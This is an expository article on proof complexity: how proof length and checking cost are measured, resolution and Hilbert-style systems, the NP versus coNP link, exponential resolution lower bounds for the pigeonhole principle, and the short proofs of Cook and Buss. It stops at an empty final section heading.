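# Proof length and checking cost in the certification of formal proofs

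## What counts as a proof, and how its length and checking cost are measured

A formal proof is a sequence of statements in which each one is an axiom or an assumption, or follows from earlier ones by a rule from a fixed list. The rules depend only on the form of the statements, so a computer can check a proof without understanding its subject. A proof assistant is a program in which people, or other programs, write statements and proofs in a formal language. It accepts a proof only if every step follows the rules. Its kernel is the part that checks finished proofs, and soundness depends on it. If the kernel is correct, a bug in the code that searches for proofs should not make the assistant accept an invalid proof.

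Some formal proofs are now far too long for a person to read. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's Claude models had proved the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis. The proof runs to 17.4 million lines in the proof assistant Lean, according to computer scientist Scott Aaronson's *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Alpöge does not yet fully understand it, according to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*. How well does the length of a machine-generated proof predict its checking cost?

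Partly by definition, a short proof in a well-designed format takes little computation to check, however hard it was to find. But a proof can also be short because its author left out steps that the checker then has to reconstruct.

### The definition of a proof system

The theory starts from propositional logic, where formulas consist of variables that are true or false, joined by "and", "or", "not" and "implies". A tautology is a formula that is true whatever values its variables take. In *The Relative Efficiency of Propositional Proof Systems* (1979), Stephen Cook and Robert Reckhow define a proof system as a function f that maps strings of symbols onto the set of tautologies and that a computer can evaluate in polynomial time. Polynomial time means the number of steps stays below some fixed power of the length of the input. A string w is a proof of the formula A if f(w) = A.

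Ordinary proofs fit this definition easily, though it looks different from those in logic textbooks. In *The Cook-Reckhow definition*, Krajíček (2019) has f return the last line of the string if the string is a valid proof, and otherwise a fixed tautology such as the constant "true". Requiring f to be onto the set of tautologies means that every output is a tautology and every tautology is an output, so all tautologies, and only tautologies, have proofs.

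Many later writers prefer an equivalent definition that uses a verifier, a polynomial-time program V that takes a formula F and a candidate proof P. F is a tautology exactly when V accepts F with some P. Hirsch (2026) cautions in *Cutting Planes and other proof systems* that V's time limit is polynomial in the combined length of F and P, and that the definition does not limit the length of P.

A truth table therefore counts as a proof. It lists every assignment of values to the variables and shows that the formula is true under each. Beame notes in *Proof Complexity and Its Applications* that a truth table can be checked in time linear in its length, but that a formula with n variables needs a table at least 2ⁿ times as long as the formula. With thirty variables the table has more than a billion rows, which makes it impractical despite the linear checking time.

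At the other extreme, the shortest possible format supplies only the formula and leaves the checker to decide whether it is a tautology. As far as anyone knows, the definition excludes this format, because no known algorithm decides tautologies in polynomial time. Beame illustrates the same contrast with the number 1906001. The number itself contains all the information needed to show that it is composite, and a program could show this by factoring it, but 1906001 = 1009 × 1889 is a proof because the reader only has to multiply.

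Between these extremes, the definition is very broad. A transcript of any correct algorithm for deciding whether formulas can be true is a proof, since a checker can replay it. Segerlind's *The Complexity of Propositional Proofs* even allows a proof in formal set theory that the formula is a tautology, because high-level mathematics might make some proofs shorter.

### Two systems at work

A Hilbert-style system, the kind found in logic textbooks, has a finite set of axiom schemas and rules, and its lines may be any formulas. It must also be implicationally complete, meaning that whenever a formula follows logically from some others, the system can derive it from them. Logicians named these systems after David Hilbert, while Cook and Reckhow called them Frege systems, after Gottlob Frege, and both names remain in use.

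Hirsch gives an example with two connectives, "implies" (→) and "not" (¬), three axiom schemas and one rule. The rule is modus ponens: from P and P → Q, infer Q. A schema is a pattern in which any formulas may replace the capital letters. To prove that p implies p, two of the three are enough:

- Weakening: P → (Q → P)
- Distribution: (P → (Q → R)) → ((P → Q) → (P → R))

The proof has five lines.

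1. (p → ((p → p) → p)) → ((p → (p → p)) → (p → p)), by distribution, with p for P, p → p for Q, and p for R
2. p → ((p → p) → p), by weakening, with p for P and p → p for Q
3. (p → (p → p)) → (p → p), by modus ponens from lines 2 and 1
4. p → (p → p), by weakening, with p for both letters
5. p → p, by modus ponens from lines 4 and 3

Checking this proof is pattern matching, but finding it is harder because nothing in the statement "p → p" suggests substituting p → p itself for Q.

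Resolution restricts each line of a proof to a clause, which is an "or" of variables and negated variables (together called literals). A formula in conjunctive normal form, or CNF, is an "and" of clauses. Resolution's only rule derives "A or B" from the clauses "A or x" and "B or not x". The rule is sound because A must hold if x is false, and B must hold if x is true. The aim is to derive the empty clause, which no assignment satisfies, and so show that the original clauses cannot all be true together.

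Take the four clauses (x or y), (x or not y), (not x or y) and (not x or not y). Each of them excludes one of the four possible assignments to x and y, so no assignment survives. Beyersdorff (2026), in *Introduction to Proof Complexity*, refutes them in three steps (his variables have different names):

1. From (x or y) and (not x or y), infer y.
2. From (x or not y) and (not x or not y), infer not y.
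3. From y and not y, infer the empty clause.

A resolution refutation counts as a proof in Cook and Reckhow's sense because a formula is a tautology exactly when its negation is unsatisfiable. If the negation is not in CNF, the standard conversion, which Beame describes, introduces a new variable for each subformula and adds two or three short clauses that define it. Resolution is complete only for refutations, so it cannot derive every consequence of a set of clauses. For example, Beyersdorff points out that it cannot derive "p or q" from p alone.

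That narrowness suits programs such as SAT solvers, which decide whether a CNF can be satisfied. The most important solvers today search by adding a new "learned" clause each time they reach a contradiction. When such a solver returns "unsatisfiable", its learned clauses amount to a resolution refutation, as Beame explains, and the solver can write them to a file as a certificate for a simpler program to check.

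### What to count

Proof size is the number of symbols in a proof, which can be much larger than the number of lines. Not counting brackets, the proof of p → p has 41 symbols (23 occurrences of p and 18 arrows) in five lines. The longest line has 17 symbols, and the statement being proved has three.

In resolution, it hardly matters whether one counts clauses or literals, because a clause never needs more literals than there are variables. A refutation with s clauses over n variables therefore contains at most s times n literals. In *P ≠ NP, Propositional Proof Complexity, and Resolution Lower Bounds for the Weak Pigeonhole Principle*, Raz follows the usual custom of counting clauses.

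Hilbert-style lines have no such limit. Let A₁ be the formula "A₀ and A₀", let A₂ be "A₁ and A₁", and so on. Then A₃₀ contains more than a billion copies of A₀, although it takes only thirty steps to build. A proof with few lines could in principle be too long to write down. Cook and Reckhow studied abbreviation as a remedy. The proof introduces a new variable, called an extension variable, as the name of a formula and uses that name from then on. Beame states that if F has a Hilbert-style proof with L lines, then with extension variables F has a proof whose size is at most a constant times L plus the square of the length of F. So, as Krajíček observes, counting the lines of a Hilbert-style proof is in effect counting the symbols of a proof in a system with abbreviations, which may well be a stronger system.

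Proof length also depends on whether derived lines can be reused. A proof is tree-like if each derived line serves as a premise at most once, so a line needed twice has to be derived twice. The three-step refutation above is tree-like. This restriction can make resolution proofs much longer. Segerlind cites a family of CNFs, of length proportional to n, that have refutations of size proportional to n when lines may be reused, but whose tree-like refutations all have size at least 2 raised to a constant times n/log n. For Hilbert-style systems, a polynomial-time procedure turns any proof into a tree-like one, so the restriction increases proof size at most polynomially.

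None of these counts measures the time needed to check a proof. The definition requires only that checking take polynomial time, and for a long proof it matters a great deal which polynomial. Suppose a proof has a billion symbols and the computer performs a billion steps a second. A checker that takes one step per symbol finishes in a second. A checker that takes as many steps as the square of the length also runs in polynomial time, but it needs a billion seconds, or about 32 years. Hirsch remarks that for this reason one would want almost linear time in practice.

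Whoever writes a proof can often choose between making it shorter and making it easier to check. In the proof of p → p, the notes "from lines 2 and 1" and "from lines 4 and 3" are not part of the formulas. Deleting them shortens the file and leaves the proof valid, but a naive checker then has to try pairs of earlier lines until it finds two that fit. This is trivial with five lines, but with a million lines there are up to a trillion ordered pairs to try for a single step. A checker that keeps an index of the lines avoids most of that search, but needs more code and memory. The deleted notes are hints in the sense that matters for certificates, and omitting them is the simplest way to make a proof shorter but harder to check.

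Checking a proof also takes memory, and a shorter proof can need more of it. When a proof reuses lines, the checker has to keep each line until its last use, and if the file does not mark that point, the checker may have to keep every line. If a tree-like proof is written in a suitable order, the checker can discard each line after its single use, and the number of lines it holds at once never exceeds roughly the depth of the tree. But a tree-like proof may be exponentially longer than one that reuses lines.

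The size of a proof gives a lower bound on the time needed to find it, since a program that produces a proof must write it down, but no useful upper bound, because a short proof may exist without any fast way to find it. Researchers call a proof system automatable if some algorithm always finds a proof in time polynomial in the combined size of the formula and its shortest proof. Many systems with short proofs are probably not automatable.

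### Short proofs for everything, and NP against coNP

Cook and Reckhow asked whether any proof system has a short proof of every tautology, where "short" means polynomial in the length of the tautology. They call such a system polynomially bounded. Truth tables and resolution are not polynomially bounded. A polynomially bounded system exists if and only if NP = coNP.

NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has short evidence that a computer can check in polynomial time. Deciding whether a formula can be satisfied is in NP, because an assignment that makes the formula true is such evidence. coNP is the class in which every "no" has such evidence. Deciding whether a formula is a tautology is in coNP, because an assignment that makes the formula false shows that the answer is "no". It is far from clear what short evidence that a formula is a tautology would look like, because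 being a tautology is a claim about all 2ⁿ assignments to the formula's n variables.

Cook and Reckhow proved that a polynomially bounded proof system for the tautologies exists if and only if NP = coNP.

Suppose first that such a system exists. Then every tautology has a short proof that a computer can check in polynomial time, so the tautology problem is in NP. Cook showed in 1971 that a polynomial-time procedure can translate any NP problem into satisfiability. Taking negations, we can translate any coNP problem into the question of whether some formula is a tautology, so all of coNP lies in NP. Swapping "yes" and "no" answers gives the reverse inclusion, so the two classes are equal.

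Conversely, suppose NP = coNP. The tautology problem is in coNP, hence in NP, so by the definition of NP some polynomial-time program accepts short evidence for every tautology and for nothing else. That program is a verifier, and the liberal definition counts the evidence as a proof even if it doesn't resemble a logical derivation.

Cook and Reckhow conjectured that no conventional proof system is polynomially bounded. Most researchers agree with them, but nobody has published a proof or a refutation. Segerlind calls the question for Hilbert-style systems the field's fundamental open problem.

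Whether NP = coNP is closely related to whether P = NP, where P is the class of problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time. If P = NP, then NP = coNP, because an algorithm that decides a problem gives the "no" answers as easily as the "yes" answers. Finding a proof would also be much closer in difficulty to checking one. Cook and Reckhow note that some algorithm could then determine, in a number of steps polynomial in n, whether a given statement of set theory has a proof of length n or less. A proof that P ≠ NP would leave open whether NP = coNP, so every tautology might still have a short proof even though no efficient method could find them all.

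P versus NP was still publicly unsettled on 28 November 2026. Five days earlier, Anthropic and OpenAI had each released a proof that VP ≠ VNP, which concerns how many additions and multiplications it takes to compute certain polynomials. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, describes VP ≠ VNP as a central algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP. According to NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem*, Anthropic's paper states that it does not resolve P versus NP. On 28 November, Basu and Sabin (2026), in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets*, reported speculation about unpublished results at the AI companies.

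### Comparing one system with another

Proof systems can be compared by simulation. A system P simulates a system Q if, for every proof in Q, P has a proof of the same formula that is at most polynomially longer. Cook and Reckhow use a stricter relation, p-simulation, which also requires a polynomial-time procedure for translating proofs in Q into proofs in P. If P simulates Q, any family of formulas with short proofs in Q also has short proofs in P, so a family that is hard for P is also hard for Q.

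Any two Hilbert-style systems simulate each other, as the five-line proof above illustrates. If one system has P → P as an extra axiom schema and Hirsch's system has to prove it, a translator can replace each use of the axiom for a formula D with those five lines, writing D in place of p. One line becomes five, and two copies of D become 23. The same method works for every rule. Each rule of one system is sound, so by implicational completeness the other system can derive the rule's conclusion from its premises, and the translator inserts that derivation at each use of the rule. Since there are finitely many rules, these derivations have a maximum length, and Cook and Reckhow prove that the number of lines and the length of the longest line each grow by at most a constant factor.

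That argument assumes that both systems use the same connectives. The result also holds in the general case, which Reckhow's thesis covers, but proving it takes much more work because of connectives such as "if and only if". The formula "A if and only if B" contains A and B twice each when it is written with "and", "or" and "not", so the number of copies doubles with each level of nesting.

Hilbert-style systems also simulate resolution, for much the same reason. A clause is already a formula, and the resolution rule takes "A or C" and "B or not C" to "A or B", where C is a single variable. A Hilbert-style system can derive this pattern for any formula C in a fixed number of lines. Resolution treats a clause as a set, while a Hilbert-style formula has its literals in a definite order with definite brackets, so the translation needs extra lines to rearrange literals and drop duplicates, but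 only polynomially many. This gives a derivation of a contradiction from the original clauses. The deduction theorem, which turns a derivation of B from the assumption A into a derivation of "A implies B", then yields a proof that the clauses cannot all hold. Cook and Reckhow note that one use of the theorem may double the length.

Resolution does not polynomially simulate Hilbert-style systems. A few families of CNFs have Hilbert-style refutations of polynomial size but only exponentially large resolution refutations. The best-known family encodes the claim that n + 1 pigeons fit into n holes with no two sharing a hole.

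## Why resolution needs exponentially many steps for the pigeonhole principle

To refute by resolution the claim that n + 1 pigeons fit into n holes, which contradicts the pigeonhole principle, we first have to write it as clauses. Let the variable x(i, j) stand for "pigeon i sits in hole j". Two kinds of clause are enough:

- Pigeon clauses: for each pigeon i, "x(i, 1) or x(i, 2) or … or x(i, n)", so that pigeon i sits in some hole.
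- Hole clauses: for each hole j and each pair of pigeons i and k, "not x(i, j) or not x(k, j)", so that the two do not share hole j.

With 11 pigeons and 10 holes there are 110 variables and 11 pigeon clauses. The 11 pigeons form 55 pairs, and each pair has one clause per hole, which makes 550 hole clauses and 561 clauses in total. With n + 1 pigeons and n holes, the number of clauses is about n³/2.

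### Refuting the smallest cases

Take three pigeons A, B and C and two holes, and write a1 for "A sits in hole 1". There are six variables and nine clauses. Two steps show that A and B cannot both avoid hole 2:

1. From (a1 or a2) and (not a1 or not b1), infer (a2 or not b1).
2. From (a2 or not b1) and (b1 or b2), infer (a2 or b2).

The same two steps for the other pairs of pigeons give (a2 or c2) and (b2 or c2). After six steps we no longer need hole 1, and six more finish the refutation:

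7. From (a2 or b2) and (not b2 or not c2), infer (a2 or not c2).
8. From (a2 or not c2) and (a2 or c2), infer a2.
9. From a2 and (not a2 or not b2), infer not b2.
10. From a2 and (not a2 or not c2), infer not c2.
11. From not b2 and (b2 or c2), infer c2.
12. From c2 and not c2, infer the empty clause.

In *Resolution and the Weak Pigeonhole Principle*, Buss and Pitassi describe a refutation for any n that follows the same pattern. For every set of k pigeons, it derives the clause that at least one of them sits in one of the holes k to n, since the first k − 1 holes cannot hold all k pigeons. It derives these clauses for all sets of two pigeons, then all sets of three, and so on. For the full set of n + 1 pigeons, no holes are left to list, so the clause is empty. The refutation has at most a constant times n³2ⁿ clauses.

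The method is slow because it treats every set of pigeons separately. With 11 pigeons, there are 2,035 sets that contain at least two pigeons but not all of them, and with 101 pigeons there are about 2.5 × 10³⁰. A person would count the pigeons and the holes, but no single clause can express "at most six pigeons sit in holes 1 to 6", because a clause is an "or" of individual placements and their negations.

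In *Resolution Lower Bounds Via The Pigeonhole Principle*, Pitassi and Orshansky (2025) explain informally why other refutations should also be very long. Each time a refutation eliminates a hole, the resulting clauses must involve at least one more pigeon, and the number of groups of pigeons grows very fast. Turning this into a proof is difficult because it must rule out every short refutation, including those that follow no sensible plan. Grigori Tseitin proved a lower bound in 1968 for regular resolution, a restricted form that never eliminates the same variable twice along one path. According to Razborov (2001), the first exponential bounds for unrestricted resolution came only in 1985.

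Haken (1985) proved in *The intractability of resolution* that resolution refutations of the pigeonhole formulas need at least 2^(cn) clauses, for some constant c > 0.

### The simplified proof

*More Pigeons, and a Proof Complexity Lower Bound* credits a much simpler proof to Beame and Pitassi, who built on work of Buss. In Beame's version, every resolution refutation for m pigeons and m − 1 holes has at least 2^(m/20) clauses. If a refutation were shorter, we could fix the places of some pigeons so that what remained was a refutation of a smaller pigeonhole formula, and this refutation would have no large clauses. That is impossible, because every refutation of a pigeonhole formula has a large clause.

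An assignment is critical if it puts m − 1 pigeons into the m − 1 holes, one in each, and leaves one pigeon out. It violates exactly one of the original clauses, the pigeon clause for the pigeon it leaves out. The proof considers only the truth values of clauses on critical assignments.

Under a critical assignment, every hole contains exactly one pigeon, so pigeon i is not in hole j exactly when one of the other pigeons is. We can therefore replace "not x(i, j)" by the "or" of x(k, j) for all pigeons k other than i. Doing this throughout a clause gives its monotone form, which has no negations and is true under the same critical assignments as the original. The monotone form may be much longer than the original clause. With 11 pigeons, for example, one negated variable becomes ten unnegated ones.

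We call a clause large if its monotone form has at least m²/10 literals, which is slightly more than a tenth of all the variables. Suppose some refutation has fewer than 2^(m/20) large clauses. By averaging, some variable x(i, j) appears in the monotone forms of at least a tenth of them. We place pigeon i in hole j by setting x(i, j) to true and every other variable for pigeon i or hole j to false. Every clause whose monotone form contains x(i, j) becomes true and drops out, and the other clauses can only get shorter. This leaves a refutation for m − 1 pigeons and m − 2 holes, with at most nine tenths as many large clauses.

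We repeat this, keeping the threshold at m²/10. We started with fewer than 2^(m/20) large clauses, so none remain after about 0.329m rounds. This leaves a refutation for at least 0.671m pigeons that has no large clause.

To get the contradiction, we need to show that every refutation for m pigeons has a clause whose monotone form contains at least 2m²/9 literals. We call pigeon i bad for a clause if some critical assignment that leaves out i makes the clause false. A hole clause has no bad pigeons and a pigeon clause has one. The empty clause is always false, so all m pigeons are bad for it. If an assignment makes the conclusion of a resolution step false, it also makes one of the two premises false, so the conclusion has at most as many bad pigeons as its premises combined. Consider the first clause in the refutation with more than m/3 bad pigeons. Its premises have at most m/3 each, so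 it has at most 2m/3.

Let t be the number of bad pigeons for that clause. Pick a bad pigeon i and a critical assignment that leaves out i and makes the clause false. Pick a pigeon k that is not bad, and let j be the hole where it sits. Replace k with i in hole j. The new critical assignment leaves out k, which is not bad, so the clause is true. The only variable that changed from false to true is x(i, j), so the monotone form must contain it.

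The m − t pigeons that are not bad all sit in different holes, so each bad pigeon contributes m − t different variables. The monotone form therefore has at least t(m − t) literals, which is at least 2m²/9 because t lies between m/3 and 2m/3. The clause (a2 or b2) in the refutation for three pigeons is an example. It is false when C sits in hole 2, so A and B are bad and C is not. Here t(m − t) is 2 × 1, and the clause has two literals.

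By this bound, the refutation left over for 0.671m pigeons must have a clause whose monotone form has at least 2/9 × (0.671m)² literals, which is just over m²/10. But we had removed every clause that large, so the original refutation must have had at least 2^(m/20) large clauses.

The same bound holds if we add clauses that forbid a pigeon from sitting in two holes or require every hole to have a pigeon. Critical assignments satisfy all of these clauses, so none of them has a bad pigeon.

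### What the bound gives in numbers

For n holes and n + 1 pigeons, the bound is 2^((n+1)/20).

| Holes | Variables | Clauses in the formula | Least number of clauses in a refutation, by the theorem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 110 | 561 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 10,100 | 505,101 | 33 |
| 500 | 250,500 | 62.6 million | 35 million |
| 1,000 | about 1 million | 500 million | 1.2 × 10¹⁵ |
| 2,000 | about 4 million | 4 billion | 1.3 × 10³⁰ |

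The theorem gives almost no information about small cases. Up to about 520 holes, the bound is lower than the number of clauses in the formula. With 100 holes, it guarantees only that a refutation has at least 33 clauses, whereas the refutation that Buss and Pitassi describe has on the order of 10³⁶. But the bound doubles with every twenty additional holes, and it applies to every resolution refutation.

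Some formulas are harder for resolution than the pigeonhole formulas, relative to their length. Nordström and de Rezende (2023) point out in *Lecture 20* that the pigeonhole formula for n holes has length N proportional to n³, so a bound exponential in n is exponential only in the cube root of N. Other families need refutations of length exponential in N, which is the most that resolution ever needs.

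### Long refutations and wide clauses

The proof above uses special features of pigeons and holes. Eli Ben-Sasson and Avi Wigderson found a more general method based on the width of a refutation, meaning the number of literals in its longest clause. They showed that a formula with a short refutation also has a fairly narrow one, so a formula that has only wide refutations has no short ones.

Suppose a formula has v variables, its longest clause has w₀ literals, and every refutation has width at least w. In Beame's version, every refutation has at least exp(E) clauses, where E is the smaller of (w − w₀)²/(2v) and w²/(8v). The bound for tree-like refutations is stronger, at least 2^(w − w₀) clauses.

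The proof again removes wide clauses by fixing variables. Some literal occurs in a large share of the wide clauses, and making it true removes every clause that contains it. Since the literal might also be false, the proof treats that case separately and then combines the two refutations, which adds at most one to the width. The combined refutation can be far longer than the original. Thapen (2014), in *A trade-off between length and width in resolution*, constructed formulas that have polynomial-length refutations but whose narrow refutations all have exponential length.

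Applying Ben-Sasson and Wigderson's relation directly to the pigeonhole formula gives no useful lower bound. The formula has v = n(n + 1) variables and a refutation of width at most 2n, which we can get by placing the pigeons one at a time and backtracking whenever two collide. The clause for each point of the search has one negated variable for each pigeon already placed and at most n more literals for the current pigeon. With w = 2n, the expression w²/8v is below 1/2, so the relation gives a lower bound of less than two clauses.

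We can get around this by allowing each pigeon only a few holes. We choose five holes at random for each pigeon and set the variables for all its other holes to false. This turns any refutation of the full formula into a refutation of the sparse formula that is no longer than the original. The sparse formula has only 5(n + 1) variables, and its pigeon clauses have five literals. With probability approaching 1 as n grows, every group of pigeons up to a size proportional to n has noticeably more holes available than it has members. When this holds, every refutation of the sparse formula has width at least proportional to n. Then w² is at least proportional to n², while v is proportional only to n, so the relation gives an exponential lower bound for the sparse formula, and hence for the full one.

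### More pigeons

Buss and Turán (1988), in *Resolution Proofs of Generalized Pigeonhole Principles*, adapted Haken's argument to m pigeons and n holes. They showed that the number of steps still grows faster than any polynomial as long as m stays well below n²/log n, even though extra pigeons make it more obvious that they cannot all fit. They could not use critical assignments, because any placement without collisions now leaves out m − n pigeons and violates that many clauses. Their lower bound is ½ × (3/2)^(n²/50m), which is about 2 × 10¹⁷ for 10,000 holes and 20,000 pigeons, but only about 1 for the same number of holes and a million pigeons. They did not know whether n² pigeons allow a refutation of polynomial length.

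Buss and Pitassi showed that extra pigeons eventually allow shorter refutations, disproving the folklore conjecture that the best refutation ignores all but n + 1 of them. Once the number of pigeons m reaches about 2^√(n log n), there is a refutation of length polynomial in m, much shorter than any refutation for n + 1 pigeons. It divides the pigeons into blocks, each slightly too large for the first a holes, where a is around √(n log n). For each block, it derives that some pigeon in the block must sit in one of the other n − a holes. It then treats each block as a single pigeon and repeats the argument with those n − a holes.

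Adding more pigeons does not bring the length down to a polynomial in n. Raz surveys the results that settled the question, which show that with n holes and any number of pigeons, a resolution refutation has length at least of order 2^(n^(1/3)). It follows that certain propositional formulations of P ≠ NP have no short resolution proofs. This leaves open whether P ≠ NP is true and whether it has a short proof in some stronger system.

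### Random formulas

Random formulas lack the regularity of the pigeonhole formulas but are also hard for resolution, which suggests that hardness is not limited to artificial examples. Beame shows that a random formula with three literals per clause and more than about 5.55 clauses per variable is unsatisfiable with probability approaching 1 as the number of variables grows. With six clauses per variable, the formula is almost certainly unsatisfiable, and almost certainly every resolution refutation of it has exponential length.

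The argument resembles the one about bad pigeons. In a typical random formula of this kind, any set of up to r clauses contains more variables than clauses, where r is proportional to n. We can then give each clause in the set its own variable and use it to make the clause true, so no such set is contradictory. The empty clause must therefore depend on more than r of the original clauses. Its derivation must include a clause that depends on between r/2 and r of them, and that clause has a number of literals proportional to n. Ben-Sasson and Wigderson's relation between clause width and proof length then implies that the proof needs exponentially many steps.

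More random clauses make refutation easier, since there are more contradictions to find. The method still rules out polynomial-size refutations for up to about n^1.5 three-literal clauses.

### Formulas with short refutations

These theorems all concern particular families or distributions of formulas, and many other unsatisfiable formulas are easy for resolution. A chain of implications from x₁ to xₙ, together with "x₁" and "not xₙ", takes about n steps to refute. A less obvious example is the claim that some finite ordering has no smallest element, which Beame refutes in polynomial size by removing one element at a time. Even when this formula is rewritten with clauses of at most three literals, every refutation contains a clause of width at least about the square root of the number of variables, so a formula can need fairly wide clauses and still have a short refutation.

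Haken's theorem is therefore a poor guide to proof length for formulas that come from engineering. When a SAT solver returns "unsatisfiable" after an hour, as happens with many large industrial formulas, its learned clauses amount to a refutation short enough to produce in that time. But on formulas that contain a pigeonhole problem, a solver that uses resolution alone needs exponentially many steps, whatever its search strategy.

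Resolution refutations cannot serve as short certificates for all unsatisfiable formulas, and Worrell presents the pigeonhole bound as the proof. The bound leaves open whether some other kind of certificate could.

Researchers are still extending these bounds to stronger systems. Braun (2026), in *An exponential lower bound for the bit pigeonhole principle*, studies resolution over parities, in which each line is an "or" of equations such as "x + y + z is odd". He writes the number of each pigeon's hole in binary, using ℓ bits for n = 2^ℓ holes, and claims that every refutation has more than exp(n/(32768ℓ²)) lines when ℓ is at least 32. At ℓ = 32, there are about 4.3 billion holes and the bound is e¹²⁸. Braun credits "substantial assistance from Claude and GPT models". The preprint, revised on 22 October 2026, needs independent checking before anyone relies on it.

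One can also ask how hard Haken's theorem itself is to prove. For a given n, a CNF can express the claim that the pigeonhole formula has a resolution refutation below some exponential size. *The Proof Analysis Problem for Constant-Depth Frege* (2026), building on work by Li, Li and Ren, shows that these CNFs have refutations only slightly longer than polynomial in a system a little stronger than resolution, whose lines are "ors" of short "ands".

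The pigeonhole formulas are hard only because resolution restricts which lines a proof may contain. As Haken noted, resolution with extension variables refutes the same formulas in polynomial length.

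## How Hilbert-style systems keep the same proof short

Cook's 1976 refutation of the pigeonhole formulas uses extension variables to formalize an ordinary proof by induction. Suppose n + 1 pigeons sit in n holes and no two share a hole. Remove the last pigeon and the last hole. If another pigeon was in the removed hole, move it to the hole the removed pigeon left empty. Now n pigeons sit in n − 1 holes, and still no two share. Repeating this eventually leaves two pigeons in one hole, which contradicts the assumption that no two share.

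### Cook's extension variables

As before, x(i, j) means that pigeon i sits in hole j. For each remaining pigeon i and remaining hole j, Cook introduces an extension variable y(i, j) as the name of the formula "x(i, j), or both x(i, n) and x(n + 1, j)". It means that pigeon i is in hole j after the move. Four clauses express the definition:

- not y(i, j) or x(i, j) or x(i, n)
- not y(i, j) or x(i, j) or x(n + 1, j)
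- y(i, j) or not x(i, j)
- y(i, j) or not x(i, n) or not x(n + 1, j)

The refutation must then derive the pigeonhole clauses for the new variables from those for the old ones. The old pigeon clause puts pigeon i in one of the holes 1 to n. If it was in a hole other than n, it stays there. If it was in hole n, then pigeon n + 1 was in some other hole j, and pigeon i moves to j. Either way, pigeon i has a hole after the move. Hirsch carries out this derivation line by line in a Hilbert-style system with extension variables.

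To prove the new hole clauses, suppose that pigeons i and k are both in hole j after the move. Either both were there already, or both came from hole n, or one was there already and the other took the place of pigeon n + 1. Each case violates an old hole clause.

Take again three pigeons A, B and C and two holes, and let a′ be the name of "a1, or both a2 and c1". Five resolution steps show that A still has a hole:

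1. From (a1 or a2) and (a′ or not a1), infer (a′ or a2).
2. From (a′ or a2) and (a′ or not a2 or not c1), infer (a′ or not c1).
3. From (a′ or not c1) and (c1 or c2), infer (a′ or c2).
4. From (a′ or c2) and (not a2 or not c2), infer (a′ or not a2).
5. From (a′ or a2) and (a′ or not a2), infer a′.

Five more steps give b′, eight give (not a′ or not b′), and two give the empty clause. That makes 20 steps and eight definition clauses, while the refutation without extension variables took 12 steps. The new variables shorten the refutation only for larger numbers of pigeons.

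With 11 pigeons and 10 holes, the first round introduces 10 × 9 = 90 new variables, the next 9 × 8 = 72, and so on down to 2 × 1, for a total of 330. *Towards the shortest DRAT proof of the Pigeonhole Principle* (Grosof, Zhang and Heule, 2022) counts the clauses in a version of Cook's proof for DRAT, a certificate format whose rules permit new variables. For 10 holes, its formulas give 1,320 clauses that define the new variables, 2,310 for deriving the new hole clauses, 54 new pigeon clauses and the empty clause, or 3,685 in all. For n holes, the total is n⁴/4 + 7n³/6 + n²/4 − 2n/3.

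| Holes | Clauses in the formula | Clauses that Cook's proof adds | Least number of clauses in a resolution refutation, by Beame's bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 561 | 3,685 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 505,101 | 26,169,100 | 33 |
| 1,000 | 500 million | 251 billion | 1.2 × 10¹⁵ |
| 2,000 | 4 billion | 4 trillion | 1.3 × 10³⁰ |

Beame's bound exceeds the length of Cook's proof only from about 720 holes on. But when Grosof and colleagues ran two leading SAT solvers, CaDiCaL and Kissat, on the same formulas, the solvers' proofs grew exponentially and were already far longer than Cook's once there were more than 10 holes.

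### Buss's proof by counting

An ordinary Hilbert-style system has no extension variables, and writing out Cook's abbreviations makes the proof exponentially long. Each new variable stands for a formula that contains three variables from the previous round, so the formulas triple in length each round. With 10 holes, the last formulas contain 3⁹ = 19,683 variables, and with 100 holes about 1.7 × 10⁴⁷. The only Hilbert-style proofs of the pigeonhole principle that Cook and Reckhow knew had exponential size, so they used the principle as an example of how extension variables seem to shorten proofs.

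In *Polynomial Size Proofs of the Propositional Pigeonhole Principle*, Buss (1987) showed that the principle has polynomial-size proofs without extension variables. His proof counts N(m), the number of holes that the first m pigeons occupy.

- N(1) is at least 1, because the first pigeon sits somewhere.
- N(m + 1) is greater than N(m), because the next pigeon cannot share a hole with an earlier one.
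- N(n + 1) is at most n, because there are only n holes.

By the first two facts, N(n + 1) is at least n + 1, which contradicts the third.

Propositional logic has no numbers, so Buss represents each binary digit of a count by a formula that is true exactly when the digit is 1. Hole j contributes 1 to N(m) if the formula "x(1, j) or … or x(m, j)" is true. The proof adds these contributions in pairs, then adds the results in pairs, and so on for about log₂ n levels. Buss also has to prove the laws of arithmetic that the proof uses, such as the law that if a ≤ b and c < d, then a + c < b + d. For numbers with p digits, the proof of this law has size at most a constant times p⁸.

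The hard part is keeping the formulas short. In ordinary addition, a carry can travel from the lowest digit to the highest, so the formula for a digit of the sum depends on all the lower digits of both numbers. In Buss's version, this formula can be longer than the longest formula for an input digit by a factor of up to a constant times p². Since p grows with log n, repeating this at every level produces formulas of length about n^(log log n), which grows faster than any polynomial in n.

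Buss avoids this with carry-save addition, a technique from circuit design that Peter Shor suggested to him. It replaces three numbers with two that have the same sum. The first number records whether each column has an odd number of 1s, and the second records the carries. For example, 7 + 5 + 6 is 111 + 101 + 110 in binary. The leftmost column has three 1s and the others have two each, so the first number is 100. Every column produces a carry, which moves one column to the left and no further, so the second number is 1110. These numbers are 4 and 14, which add up to 18.

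The proof therefore represents each partial count as two numbers whose sum is the count. To combine two partial counts, it reduces the four numbers to three and then to two. Each new digit depends on a fixed number of old digits, so each level multiplies the length of the formulas by at most a constant. If that constant were 8, log₂ n levels would multiply the length by at most n³. The proof uses ordinary addition only once, at the end, to add the last two numbers.

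Buss estimated that proofs of size at most a constant times n²⁰ exist, but did not try to find the smallest exponent. This bound is polynomial but useless as a practical guarantee, since n²⁰ is 10²⁰ for ten holes. If we ignore the constant, Beame's lower bound for resolution overtakes n²⁰ only at about 4,900 holes.

### The exponential gap and the cost of checking

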